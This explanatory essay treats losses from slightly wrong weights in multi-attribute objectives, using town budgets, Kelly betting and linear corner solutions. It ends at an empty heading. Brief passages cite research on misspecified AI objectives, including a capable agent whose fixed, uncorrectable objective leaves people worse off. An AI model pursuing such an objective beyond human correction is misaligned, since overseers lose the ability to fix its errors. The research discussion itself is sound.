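# How much is lost when an objective weighs the right values slightly wrongly

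## Weights, options and what counts as a small error

Most decisions serve several ends, and the decision-maker has to settle how much each end counts against the others. Decision analysts express this as a set of numbers called weights. Whether a committee debates the weights or a machine infers them from examples, they are unlikely to be exactly right, so it matters how much worse an error makes the outcome. An agent that values all the right things but gives one slightly too much weight may still get nearly everything it could have had. It may also reach a quite different outcome, which can be much worse or hardly worse at all.

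### One budget, two goods

A town has $100 million to divide between clinics and parks. Its objective values two *attributes*, health care and green space, each measured for simplicity in millions of dollars spent. The *available options* are all the ways of using the money. Any option that leaves money unspent is a poor one, because the town could spend the rest on parks without taking any from clinics. The options that spend all the money form the *trade-off frontier*, or Pareto frontier, where the town cannot improve one attribute without worsening the other. In real choices, the serious candidates can be few. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, re-examined a choice among 80 kinds of police ammunition, compared on stopping power and on the risk of killing. Only three of the 80 could be best, whatever weights the two attributes were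 given.

To rank the options, the town needs a measure of overall value. The usual one is a weighted sum:

V(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, and uᵢ is a *value function* that converts the level into points. The *weight* wᵢ is the amount that one point on attribute i adds to overall value. Analysts normally make the weights sum to 1. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British civil servants, restricts the weighted sum to cases where the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the level of a third. When people refuse to compare two attributes because "it depends" on another, this condition may not hold.

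Suppose each of the town's value functions is the square root of the money spent, in millions, so that spending nothing earns 0 points and spending the whole budget earns 10. The first million spent on parks then adds 1 point, and the hundredth adds about 0.05. These are *diminishing returns*, which the British guide treats as common. In its example of a call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, and going from 180 to 200 is worth about 10.

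The *true weights* are the relative importance that the attributes really have, by whatever standard will be used to judge the outcome. Suppose they are 0.75 for health care and 0.25 for green space. The best split, or *optimum*, is the one where the last dollar spent on each adds the same value. Because value here depends on the square root of spending, the optimum divides the money in proportion to the squares of the weights, which is 9 to 1. Clinics get $90 million and parks get $10 million, for a value of 7.906.

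Now a finance officer who has never seen the true weights treats the two goods as equally important. These *assumed weights* of 0.5 and 0.5 lead to a split of $50 million each, which by the true weights is worth 7.071. The *loss* is the difference:

loss = V(x\*) − V(x̂) = 7.906 − 7.071 = 0.835

where x\* is the best available option, x̂ is the option chosen under the assumed weights, and the true weights value both. The loss cannot be negative, since nothing beats x\*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and reward, call the same quantity regret. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as the optimal value under the given weights minus the return the agent actually collects.

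### Three quantities that come apart

The officer's mistake can be measured by the error in the weights, the dollars moved and the value lost. The table shows all three as the assumed weight on green space rises from its true 0.25.

| Assumed weights (health, green) | Error in green weight | Clinics / parks ($ million) | Money moved ($ million) | Value lost (points) | Loss as share of best value |
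|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | none | 90 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.70, 0.30 | +20% | 84.5 / 15.5 | 5.5 | 0.027 | 0.3% |
| 0.50, 0.50 | +100% | 50 / 50 | 40 | 0.835 | 10.6% |
| 0.25, 0.75 | +200% | 10 / 90 | 80 | 3.162 | 40% |

In the second row, a weight that is 20% too high raises the parks budget by 55%, but the town loses only about a third of one percent of the value it could have had. The error therefore has a much larger effect on the parks budget than on value. The last two rows match McClelland's results for a frontier shaped like a quarter circle, where equal weights kept 90% of the best attainable utility and reversed weights lost 40%. The town's frontier has the same shape when plotted in points instead of dollars.

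The three quantities can also change by very different amounts if the town has to pick one of three ready-made packages. A weight could then move a long way without changing the choice, until a slight further move switched it. If the packages on either side of the switch are equally good by the true weights, switching loses no value, even if the packages are very different.

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, examined the measures that analysts used to judge whether a medical decision was sensitive to its inputs. Those measures tracked how likely the recommended treatment was to change but ignored how much the payoff changed with it. The change in payoff was often small, so the measures could greatly overstate sensitivity. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, re-examined a published analysis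 of treatments for a throat cancer. Surgery followed by radiation had come out best, at 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival, and the original analysts had called that recommendation sensitive to five inputs. Two of those inputs were quality-of-life adjustments, which are similar to value weights.

Felli and Hazen calculated how much a doctor would gain on average by learning an input exactly before choosing. This gain equals the probability that the knowledge changes the choice, multiplied by the average loss from keeping the original choice in those cases. For each of the five inputs, it was less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. For all the uncertain inputs together, it was about six weeks, or 5.6%, which they did consider significant. Their calculation averages the loss over all the possible true values, while the table takes one error at a time, but both separate whether the choice changes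 from how much is lost when it does.

### A weight belongs to a scale

A weight is shorthand for a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much gain on one objective compensates for achieving less on another. Trade-offs have units, such as dollars of rent per mile of commuting. Saying only that rent is "more important" than distance leaves out the units, and without them a numerical weight has no meaning.

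*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) gives the example of an apartment hunter who values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as a commute cut from 15 miles to 5. The analyst scores each attribute from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 100 for the best. If the rent cut earns 10 points and the shorter commute 50, a point of rent must weigh five times as much as a point of distance for the two to count equally. If the search then narrows to apartments between 5 and 15 miles from work, the same ten miles span the whole distance scale and earn 100 points, so a point of rent must weigh ten times as much. With weights that sum to 1, the weight on distance drops from 0.167 to 0.091.

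The apartment hunter's tastes have not changed. An analyst who kept the old ratio of 5 would give distance twice its proper weight relative to rent. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's general rule is to multiply an attribute's old weight by the ratio of its new range of value to its old one, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.

*Swing weights* follow this rule because the analyst asks how much it is worth to move an attribute from its worst level to its best, compared with doing the same for each of the other attributes. The Government Analysis Function insists on this method because people otherwise give a criterion such as safety a very high weight because of its name, even where the options hardly differ in safety. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, say that importance weights, which ignore range, have no mathematical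 definition.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) uses a car purchase to show what can happen when a weight set for one range is applied to another. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches that $200 gap over a full ten-point scale and keeps the 0.7, the cheapest car wins, although no car scores lower on any of the other three attributes. The 0.7 was set for a price range of $8,000. Adjusting every weight to the range actually on offer lowers the price weight to 0.179, and the most expensive car wins because it is the best on everything else. Monat instead keeps the weights and fixes the ends of each scale at what the buyer would call terrible and excellent. Either method works if each weight stays matched to its scale,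 but most people don't manage this unaided. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), directly stated importance weights did not respond to range at all.

Software objectives carry the same risk. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the errors that language models make when they translate a problem described in words into an optimisation program. In one case, a factory schedule minimises cost plus carbon emissions, each with a weight of 1. If the program measures cost in dollars and emissions in tons, a ton of carbon is worth one dollar. If it measures cost in thousands of dollars, the same weights make a ton worth a thousand dollars.

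### How large is an error, and how large is a loss?

The *absolute error* in a weight is the assumed weight minus the true one, and the *proportional error* is that difference as a fraction of the true weight. The same absolute error can be trivial or gross, depending on the true weight. In the second row of the town's table, both weights are off by 0.05, which is a proportional error of 20% for green space but under 7% for health care. If an attribute's true weight were 0.01, adding 0.05 would make it count six times as much as it should.

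Multiplying every weight by ten makes each one 900% too high but changes no decision, because only the ratios between weights affect the choice. A percentage error is therefore meaningful only if the weights have a fixed total or the percentage refers to a ratio. For example, the town's true ratio of health care to green space is 3, and weights of 0.70 and 0.30 make it 2.33, which is 22% too low.

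The size of a loss also depends on the units. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that a policy with a regret of 1 under some reward function has a regret of 10 if the designer multiplies the rewards by ten, although the best behaviour stays the same. Dividing the loss by the best attainable value solves this, but the result then depends on where the scale's zero is. If the town is given 100 points for amenities it already has, the officer's equal split still loses 0.835 points, but the share lost falls from 10.6% to 0.8%. For this reason, the British guide warns readers to compare only differences in overall value and never to describe one option as having twice the benefit of another.

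*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proposes measuring the proportion of attainable value that a policy loses, which requires a floor as well as an optimum. The worst way for the town to spend its full budget is to put everything into parks, for 2.5 points. The equal split loses 15.4% of the gap between that floor and the optimum. If the floor is instead a town that spends nothing, the equal split loses 10.6%. A claim that some error destroys "most of the value" can therefore depend heavily on the choice of floor.

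### Misweighted, missing and wrongly shaped values

The finance officer held both of the town's values but balanced them badly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define this as misweighting, where the agent's reward and the true reward cover the same desiderata but differ on their relative importance. A *misweighted value* has some weight, but too much or too little, while a *missing value* has none. A *wrongly shaped value* may have the right weight but the wrong value function, so the agent misjudges how quickly the benefit of each additional unit declines.

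Published classifications make these distinctions differently. Pan and colleagues use the term ontological misspecification for rewards that use different desiderata to capture the same concept. They include a simulated pandemic policy that ignores political cost, which counts as a missing value under the definitions here. Li and colleagues put omitted terms, wrong weights and wrong mathematical forms in separate classes. Their example of a wrong form is a haulage model that spreads the fixed cost of each truck into an average price per ton, so that many small loads look almost as cheap as a few full ones. They also describe a coding error that adds a warehouse's total holding cost once for every product. With twelve products, this makes the weight on holding cost twelve times too high.

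In the town example, the outcome alone may not reveal which kind of error an agent has made. An officer who ignores green space gives all $100 million to clinics. So does an officer who has the weights exactly right but believes that every million does as much good as the last, because clinics have a weight of 0.75 and green space has 0.25. Either way the town gets 7.5 points, a loss of 5.1%. That is less than half the loss under equal weights, so leaving a value out is not always worse than giving it the wrong weight.

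*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why omission is dangerous. It models an agent with limited resources whose objective mentions only some of the attributes people care about. If the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum, because any resources left there could still increase something the objective rewards. The harm depends on how bad that minimum is. In the town, it means no parks, which is tolerable when the value function is a square root. If the function were a logarithm, which falls without limit as spending approaches zero, the loss from ignoring parks would be infinite, while the loss from the equal split would still be finite.

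Much of the recent interest in these distinctions comes from work on artificial intelligence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down in full, so AI systems pursue approximations of them. Designers can typically modify an approximation that causes trouble, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in their model that a person who keeps updating an incomplete objective can go on gaining from the agent. Marklund and colleagues study an objective that stays fixed, and prove that under certain conditions a capable enough agent pursuing it leaves people worse off than a policy chosen in complete ignorance would. A powerful system whose values nobody could correct any longer would have a fixed objective, including any errors in its weights. Whether nearly right values would then be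 good enough is disputed, and neither result settles it, because neither isolates the case where every value is present and only the weights are slightly off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model missing values, while Marklund and colleagues measure how much information an objective carries about human preferences as a whole.

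## Why diminishing returns make the loss second-order

The town's loss shrinks much faster than the error in the weight that causes it. Suppose the finance officer first gives green space a weight of 0.35 instead of the true 0.25, then halves the error three times.

| Assumed weight on green space | Error | Money moved ($ million) | Value lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 12.48 | 0.1169 |
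| 0.30 | 0.05 | 5.52 | 0.0273 |
| 0.275 | 0.025 | 2.58 | 0.0066 |
| 0.2625 | 0.0125 | 1.24 | 0.0016 |

Each time the error halves, the money moved roughly halves and the loss falls to about a quarter. The loss is *second-order*, meaning it grows with the square of the error, whereas a *first-order* loss grows in proportion to the error and would only halve.

### Where the square comes from

The best split is $90 million for clinics and $10 million for parks, where the last dollar does equal good in either use. Moving $1 million from clinics to parks therefore does almost no harm. Parks gain 0.0386 points and clinics lose 0.0396, so the town is worse off by 0.001. By the time the officer moves a sixth million, an extra dollar does less good in parks and more in clinics, and that million alone loses 0.009 points. The loss from each further million rises roughly in step with the number already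 moved. Plotted against the amount moved, these losses form something close to a triangle, whose area is the total loss. Its base and height both grow with the amount moved, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of that amount.

In symbols, let F(s) be the true value when parks get s million and clinics get the rest. F has zero slope at the best split s\*, so

F(s\*) − F(s) ≈ ½k(s − s\*)²

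where k is the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope steepens as the split moves away from the best one. For the town, k is about 0.0022. The formula puts the cost of moving $1.24 million at 0.0017 points, close to the true 0.0016.

The next step is to find how far the officer moves. He chooses the split at which value has zero slope under his own, assumed weights. If he overweights green space by a small amount ε, and underweights health care by the same amount, the slope at the old optimum tilts towards parks by cε. Here c is the combined effect of one more million on the two attributes' points, about 0.21 for the town. He shifts money until the curvature has cancelled the tilt, which happens when

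s − s\* ≈ cε/k

For the town this is 96ε, so an error of 0.01 moves about $0.96 million. Putting the movement into the formula for the loss gives

loss ≈ c²ε²/(2k)

or about 10ε² points.

The curvature, k, is in the denominator of the loss. When returns diminish quickly, misallocating a given amount of money causes a larger loss, but a given error in the weights leads the officer to misallocate so much less money that the total loss is smaller. As returns become nearly linear, k approaches zero and the same error causes a larger loss.

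Engineers use the same argument when they tune a process they only partly understand. *Regret Minimization in Scalar, Static, Non-linear Optimization Problems* (Wang, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) considers an input whose best setting depends on an unknown number θ, such as the make-up of a growth medium for producing pharmaceuticals. Its worked example minimizes u² + 2(θ + 1)u over the input u, so the best input is −(θ + 1). An engineer who misjudges θ by 0.1 sets the input wrong by 0.1, and the result is 0.01 above the minimum, exactly the square of the error.

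### The envelope theorem

Economists reach the same conclusion through the *envelope theorem*. Let M(w) be the best value attainable when the weights are w. A slight change in one weight changes the score of the current option and may also change which option is best. By the theorem, the change of option contributes nothing to the rate at which M changes. *The Envelope Theorem*, lecture notes from 2025, derives this with the chain rule. The contribution from changing the option is the rate at which the option moves multiplied by the slope of value at the optimum, which is zero. The usual proof assumes a single best option that varies smoothly, but according to the textbook *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, the conclusion requires only that M be differentiable.

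The weights still matter. Suppose the true weight on green space rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and the weight on health care falls by the same amount. The best attainable value drops by 0.062 points, a first-order change, because the town is now judged more on the attribute where it scores lower. If the officer doesn't notice and keeps the old split, the value drops by only another 0.001 points.

For a weighted sum, the theorem also yields an exact formula for the loss, whatever the size of the error. Write w for the true weights, w′ for the assumed ones and x̂ for the option chosen under w′. Then

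loss = M(w) − [M(w′) + Σ(wᵢ − w′ᵢ)uᵢ(x̂ᵢ)]

The bracket is the true value of x̂. By the envelope theorem, it is also the height at w of the line or plane tangent to M at w′, so the loss is the gap between M and its tangent. For a smooth curve, this gap grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch, so the loss is again second-order. For the town, M is 10 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. At the true weights, M is 7.906 and the tangent taken at equal weights is 7.071, so the officer lost 0.835 points.

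### Many attributes at once

With more than two attributes, money can move in several directions, and a matrix takes the place of the single curvature k. Let Δw be the list of errors in the weights and Δx the list of resulting changes in the choice, measured along the trade-off frontier. Let H be the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of true value at the optimum, with its sign reversed so that it measures how sharply value falls away. Let C record how much each weight tilts the slope in each direction. Then

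Δx ≈ H⁻¹CΔw

loss ≈ ½ΔxᵀHΔx ≈ ½Δwᵀ(CᵀH⁻¹C)Δw

The steps are the same as in the two-attribute case, with tables in place of single numbers. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) contains the same triple product, but there the decision-maker is wrong about a probability distribution instead of a set of weights. The random error in an estimate from n observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and four times as much data halves the error and quarters the loss.

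The matrix also shows which patterns of error cause large losses and which cause small ones. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number, for example, causes no loss. Lan and colleagues find something similar for probability models, where errors in some directions affect the decision so little that the effect is smaller than the noise in the data.

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth applied this kind of expansion to the question of whether human value is "fragile", meaning that a slightly wrong account of it would lead to a far worse world. He sketched a utility function u, which ranks possible worlds numerically, and expanded it to second order around the best one. The Hessian's eigenvectors are independent directions in which the world could change, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of u along them. If real constraints permit changes only along directions with eigenvalues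 near zero, every reachable world near the best one is almost as good. If they permit changes along directions with large eigenvalues, an agent pursuing a slightly different function u′ may push the world along one of them, greatly reducing u. Wentworth added that the toy model had many problems.

One difficulty is that the sketch starts from how far the world moves, without specifying the error that moved it. If u′ differs from u only by a slight change in weights, then u′ also curves sharply in the directions where u does, so the misweighted agent would tend not to move far along them. The more worrying case is a direction in which u curves sharply and u′ is nearly flat, but a slight change in weights can't produce this unless the curvature comes from an attribute whose weight is already tiny.

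### Logarithmic values worked in full

The arithmetic is cleanest when each value function is a logarithm, so that every doubling of the resources spent on an attribute adds the same amount of value. Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 among several attributes whose true weights sum to 1. True value is

V(x) = w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + … + wₙ ln xₙ

An extra unit spent on attribute i adds value at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ. At the optimum this rate is the same for every attribute, which means that each xᵢ is proportional to its weight. Since the shares and the weights both sum to 1, the best choice is simply xᵢ = wᵢ. An agent with assumed weights w′ chooses xᵢ = w′ᵢ by the same reasoning, and the loss is

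loss = Σwᵢ ln wᵢ − Σwᵢ ln w′ᵢ = Σwᵢ ln(wᵢ/w′ᵢ)

Statisticians call this sum the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy, of w′ from w, and write it D(w‖w′). It is zero when the two sets of weights agree and positive otherwise.

Multiplying the whole budget by m adds ln m to value, so a loss of L is equivalent to wasting a share 1 − e^(−L) of the budget and spending the rest perfectly. Measuring the loss as a share of the budget avoids the previous section's difficulty about where to put the zero of the scale.

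In this example, the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows what happens when the agent overweights the attribute with the largest weight by a given percentage and underweights the other two by the same percentage.

| Assumed weights | Proportional error in every weight | Exact loss | Equivalent share of resources wasted | Square-law estimate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525, 0.285, 0.19 | 5% | 0.00125 | 0.13% | 0.00125 |
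| 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 10% | 0.0050 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | 20% | 0.0204 | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 50% | 0.144 | 13% | 0.125 |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 90% | 0.830 | 56% | 0.405 |

An agent that gets every budget line wrong by 10% wastes the equivalent of only half a percent of its resources, and doubling the errors quadruples the waste.

The last column comes from expanding the logarithm. Write eᵢ = w′ᵢ − wᵢ for the absolute error in weight i. To second order, wᵢ ln(wᵢ/w′ᵢ) is −eᵢ + eᵢ²/(2wᵢ). Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the errors sum to zero and the first-order terms cancel. What remains is

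loss ≈ ½Σeᵢ²/wᵢ

For assumed weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, this is half of 0.0025/0.5 + 0.0009/0.3 + 0.0004/0.2, or 0.005.

Because wᵢ is in the denominator, the same absolute error does more damage when the true weight is smaller. If two attributes each have a true weight of 0.5, shifting 0.05 from one to the other wastes about 0.5% of resources. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, shifting 0.05 away from the smaller one wastes 2.0%, while shifting 0.05 towards it wastes 1.1%. The square-law formula gives 1.4% in both directions, so it misses the extra loss from underweighting an attribute that already gets little. As the assumed weight falls to zero, the loss in value grows without limit, which is why leaving out parks caused an infinite loss for a town with logarithmic values.

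If rᵢ = eᵢ/wᵢ is the proportional error in each weight, the loss is about ½Σwᵢrᵢ², half the weighted average of the squared proportional errors. A 10% error therefore matters less on a minor attribute than on a major one, whereas an absolute error of a given size matters more. The number of attributes doesn't matter in itself. An agent with a thousand attributes, each weighted about 10% too high or too low, still loses only about 0.5% in total.

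### The same formula at the racetrack

John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) derives this optimum for a gambler who gets advance word of results over an unreliable wire and can reinvest his winnings. Over a long run of bets, his fortune depends on the average logarithm of its growth, so he should divide his money among the possible results in proportion to their probabilities. The probabilities correspond to the true weights, and the stakes to the budget. The result depends on reinvestment. Kelly pointed out that if the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

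Cover and Thomas (1991) prove in *Elements of Information Theory* that a gambler who divides his money by the wrong probabilities lowers his wealth's growth rate by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and his. In a three-horse race with true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a gambler who bets 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 of his money typically falls to half the wealth of a rival who bets the true chances after about 138 races. Doubling the error, to bets of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, cuts this to about 34 races.

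Even a small error can decide whether a gambler makes or loses money. When the track takes no cut, the posted odds imply a set of probabilities, and Cover and Thomas show that the gambler's growth rate is the bookmaker's divergence from the true probabilities minus the gambler's own. If the bookmaker's odds imply 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 and the gambler bets fractions of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, the gambler's money shrinks by about 1.5% per race. His own error costs only 2% of his capital, but that is four times what he gains from the bookmaker's error.

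The racetrack is the worst case of a more general rule. In *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, Barron and Cover consider an investor in any stock market who chooses the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. They prove that acting on a wrong distribution of returns lowers that expected logarithm by at most the divergence between the true distribution and the wrong one. The loss can be much smaller. In one of their examples, one stock always returns the investor's stake and another returns either half or three-quarters of it. Knowing in advance which it will be is worth nothing, since the investor should avoid the second stock either way.

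### What the square law needs

The result depends on several conditions: smooth value and a smooth frontier, an optimum away from the ends of the available range, curvature that isn't close to zero, the right value functions, and a small error in the weights. When one of them fails, the loss isn't always large, but it depends on the error differently.

Smoothness fails when the options are separate instead of forming a continuous range. In *The Envelope Theorem*, an agent chooses among three actions worth 1, θ/4 + 3/2 and θ + 1. The best action switches from the second to the third when θ passes 2/3. If θ is 1, the agent loses nothing by believing any value above 2/3, but loses 0.25 by believing a value slightly below it. When the true θ is just above 2/3, an error barely large enough to change the choice causes a loss three-quarters the size of the error. The loss from such errors is therefore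 proportional to the error rather than to its square.

An optimum at the end of the range need not have zero slope. Suppose the town already owns parks worth $20 million of spending, and green space depends on the total. With the true weights, all $100 million of new money should then go to clinics. Any assumed weight on green space up to about 0.31 leads to the same choice, so there is no loss. Beyond that, the officer starts to fund parks, and the loss rises in direct proportion to the money he moves. The first million lowers the score by 0.010 points, roughly ten times as much as in the original example.

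If true value has no curvature at the optimum, a small weight error can move the choice much further. Suppose true value falls with the fourth power of the distance from the best option, and a weight error adds a small constant slope. The chosen option then moves in proportion to the cube root of the error. Halving the error cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2 for a first-order loss and 4 for a second-order loss.

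Getting the shape of the value functions wrong can cause a loss even when the weights are perfect. If the officer has the true weights but believes that value is logarithmic when it follows a square root, he gives clinics $75 million and parks $25 million. The town loses 0.161 points, or 2.0%. Because this split is not the optimum, any error in the weights now has a first-order effect as well. Overweighting green space by 0.05 raises the loss by a further 0.101 points, compared with 0.027 for an officer with the right value functions. Underweighting it by 0.05 halves the loss, because the two mistakes partly cancel.

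Lan and colleagues find a related pattern when they compare ways of learning from data. Fitting a model first and then optimising gives the lowest expected loss in large samples if the model's assumed form is nearly right. If the form is badly wrong relative to the noise in the data, this method does worst, and choosing whatever would have performed best on the observed data does better.

The square law is an approximation around the optimum. When the officer reverses the town's weights, it predicts a loss of 2.5 points, but the real loss is 3.2. The gap is wider with logarithmic values, as the 90% row of the table shows. "Second-order" describes how fast the loss shrinks as the error shrinks, so a second-order loss can still be large if the number multiplying the squared error is large.

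### Small losses overall, larger ones for some

A mistake can cause only a second-order loss for the person who makes it while affecting other people to first order. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made this point in 1985 about what they called near-rational behaviour. In one example, a firm that sets its own price leaves it unchanged after a small increase in the money supply. The old price is still close to the top of the profit curve, so the firm loses only an amount proportional to the square of the shock. Each firm therefore has little reason to correct its price, even though total output and employment can change in direct proportion to the shock if many firms do the same.

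Misweighted attributes raise the same problem whenever somebody values one of them above its true weight. In the logarithmic example, an agent that underweights the third attribute by 10% wastes the equivalent of 0.5% of all resources, but somebody who cares only about that attribute loses 10% of its funding. With a 1% error, the overall waste falls to 0.005%, but that person still loses 1%. The overall loss is tiny because gains on other attributes offset the loss on this one, but those gains don't help somebody who values only this one.

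In the town, setting the weight on green space to 0.30 lowers overall value by 0.3%. A resident who cares only about health care loses 3.1% of what she values, while one who cares only about green space gains 25% and has no reason to want the error corrected.

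## Linear objectives and corner solutions

The square law relies on diminishing returns, which make each misallocated dollar lose slightly more value than the one before. Under a linear objective, every unit of an attribute adds the same value as the last. A small error in the weights may then leave the choice unchanged or reverse it, and even a complete reversal can lose very little value.

### Why the best option is at a corner

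Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 between two goods with true weights of 0.51 and 0.49. If value is linear in spending, giving a to the first good and b to the second is worth

V = 0.51a + 0.49b

Each one percent of the budget moved from the second good to the first adds the same 0.0002 to the agent's objective, so the agent has no reason to stop until the whole budget goes to the first good. This is a *corner solution*, an optimum at an extreme of the available options.

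The same happens when the options form a polygon, or a *polytope*, its counterpart in higher dimensions. Every option is a mixture of the corners, and under a linear objective its value is the weighted average of the corners' values. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no mixture is worth more than the best corner. If two neighbouring corners tie for best, so do all the mixtures of them.

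The town's true weights are still 0.75 on health care and 0.25 on green space. It must now choose one of three packages, or a mixture of them, and value is linear in the points.

| Package | Health points | Green points | Chosen when the assumed weight on green space is | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 10 | 0 | below 0.286 | 7.50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8 | 5 | 0.286 to 0.667 | 7.25 | 0.25 (3.3%) |
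| Parks | 0 | 9 | above 0.667 | 2.25 | 5.25 (70%) |

The loss rises in steps. A finance officer who gives green space no weight still picks the right package. Raising the assumed weight from 0.28 to 0.29 changes the choice, but raising it further to 0.66, more than two and a half times the true weight, does not change it again.

An officer can sometimes tell that an error is harmless without knowing the true weights. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) uses the *distance to degeneracy*, which is how far an objective is from the nearest tie between corners. If that distance is greater than the largest possible error, every objective within the margin of error leads to the same decision, so the loss is zero. An officer who sets the weight on green space at 0.25, and is sure the error is at most 0.03, can stop refining it because the nearest tie is 0.036 away.

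### What a complete flip costs

Suppose the agent with two goods has its weights swapped, so that it uses 0.49 and 0.51 when the true weights are 0.51 and 0.49. It then spends its whole budget on the second good instead of the first. This is the largest possible change in the allocation, but it lowers the value by the true weights only from 0.51 to 0.49. The loss of 0.02 is about 4% of the best attainable value.

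A small error in the weights can reverse the agent's choice only if the two corners are nearly tied under the true weights, and in that case choosing the wrong corner loses little. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same reversal would lose 0.8 out of 0.9, or 89%, but the agent would have to mistake a weight of 0.9 for one below 0.5.

### An inequality for every case

A short proof covers smooth objectives and linear ones together. Let x\* be the best option under the true weights w and x̂ the option the agent chooses under its assumed weights w′. Let dᵢ be the score of x\* on attribute i minus the score of x̂. Then

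loss = Σwᵢdᵢ

The agent chose x̂ because no option scores higher under w′, so Σw′ᵢdᵢ is zero or negative. Subtracting it can't make the right-hand side smaller, which gives

loss ≤ Σ(wᵢ − w′ᵢ)dᵢ ≤ Σ|wᵢ − w′ᵢ||dᵢ|

The loss is therefore at most the error in each weight multiplied by the change in that attribute, added up over all the attributes. The proof requires that the agent choose the best option under its own weights and that both objectives be weighted sums of the same attribute scores. It doesn't require smoothness, diminishing returns or a small error.

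For the flip, the middle expression is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.04, twice the true loss. The extra 0.02 is the gain the agent believes it made by its choice. If the assumed weights only just favour the second good, the agent believes it gained almost nothing, and the bound is almost exact.

How the loss shrinks with the error depends on how far the outcome moves. In the original town, where value follows the square root of spending, an error of 0.05 in each weight lowers the health score by 0.30 and raises the green score by 0.78. The bound on the loss is the error times the sum of these changes, or 0.054, and the true loss is 0.027. Halving the error roughly halves both changes, so the bound falls to about a quarter of its size, 0.013, and the loss is second-order in the error.

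With the three packages, an error of 0.05 moves the scores by 2 and 5 points and loses 0.25. An error of 0.04 has the same effect, and an error below 0.036 causes no movement and no loss. So if the true weights don't produce a tie between packages, a small enough error loses nothing. But an officer who knows only that the error is at most ε can't rule out a tie nearby. In the worst case, the true weights are just on one side of the tie and the assumed weights are at it or just past it. The loss is then ε times the 7 points of movement between the clinics and mixed packages, which is first-order in ε.

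Similar inequalities appear in work on changing objectives and on prediction. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) considers an agent that keeps its old plan after its objective changes, and bounds the loss by the size of the change times the distance between the old and new optima. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) uses the largest possible distance instead of the actual one. If no decision is further than B from zero, no two decisions are more than 2B apart, so the loss is at most 2B times the error. This version is simpler to use because it doesn't require knowing how far the choice moved, but it can only give a first-order bound.

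### Averages over many decisions

An agent that makes many different linear decisions can have a second-order loss on average, even though the loss from each mistake is first-order. Hu and colleagues give an example in which a planner chooses z between −1 and 1 to minimize x times z, where x varies from case to case and is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. The right choice is −1 when x is positive and 1 when it is negative. A planner who underestimates x by 0.1 chooses wrongly only when x is between 0 and 0.1, which is 5% of cases. Each of those mistakes loses 2x, or 0.1 on average, so the average loss over all cases is 0.005. Halving the planner's error halves both the number of mistakes and the average loss from each, so the average loss over all cases falls to a quarter.

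Hu and colleagues simulated a planner who estimates the weights from n observations. The average loss fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate that the general bound guarantees.

Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that the same pattern holds for any polytope. If the error has size ε, the average loss is about ½κε². The number κ is larger when near-ties are common, when the tied corners are far apart, and when the error shifts the objective directly from favoring one corner toward favoring the other. In tests on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, they estimated the exponent of ε at between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the predicted 2.

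The proof requires the cases to be spread smoothly, without clustering at a tie. The result is also an average, so it gives little assurance to an agent that makes one large decision or repeats the same near-tied decision thousands of times.

### The proportional guarantee

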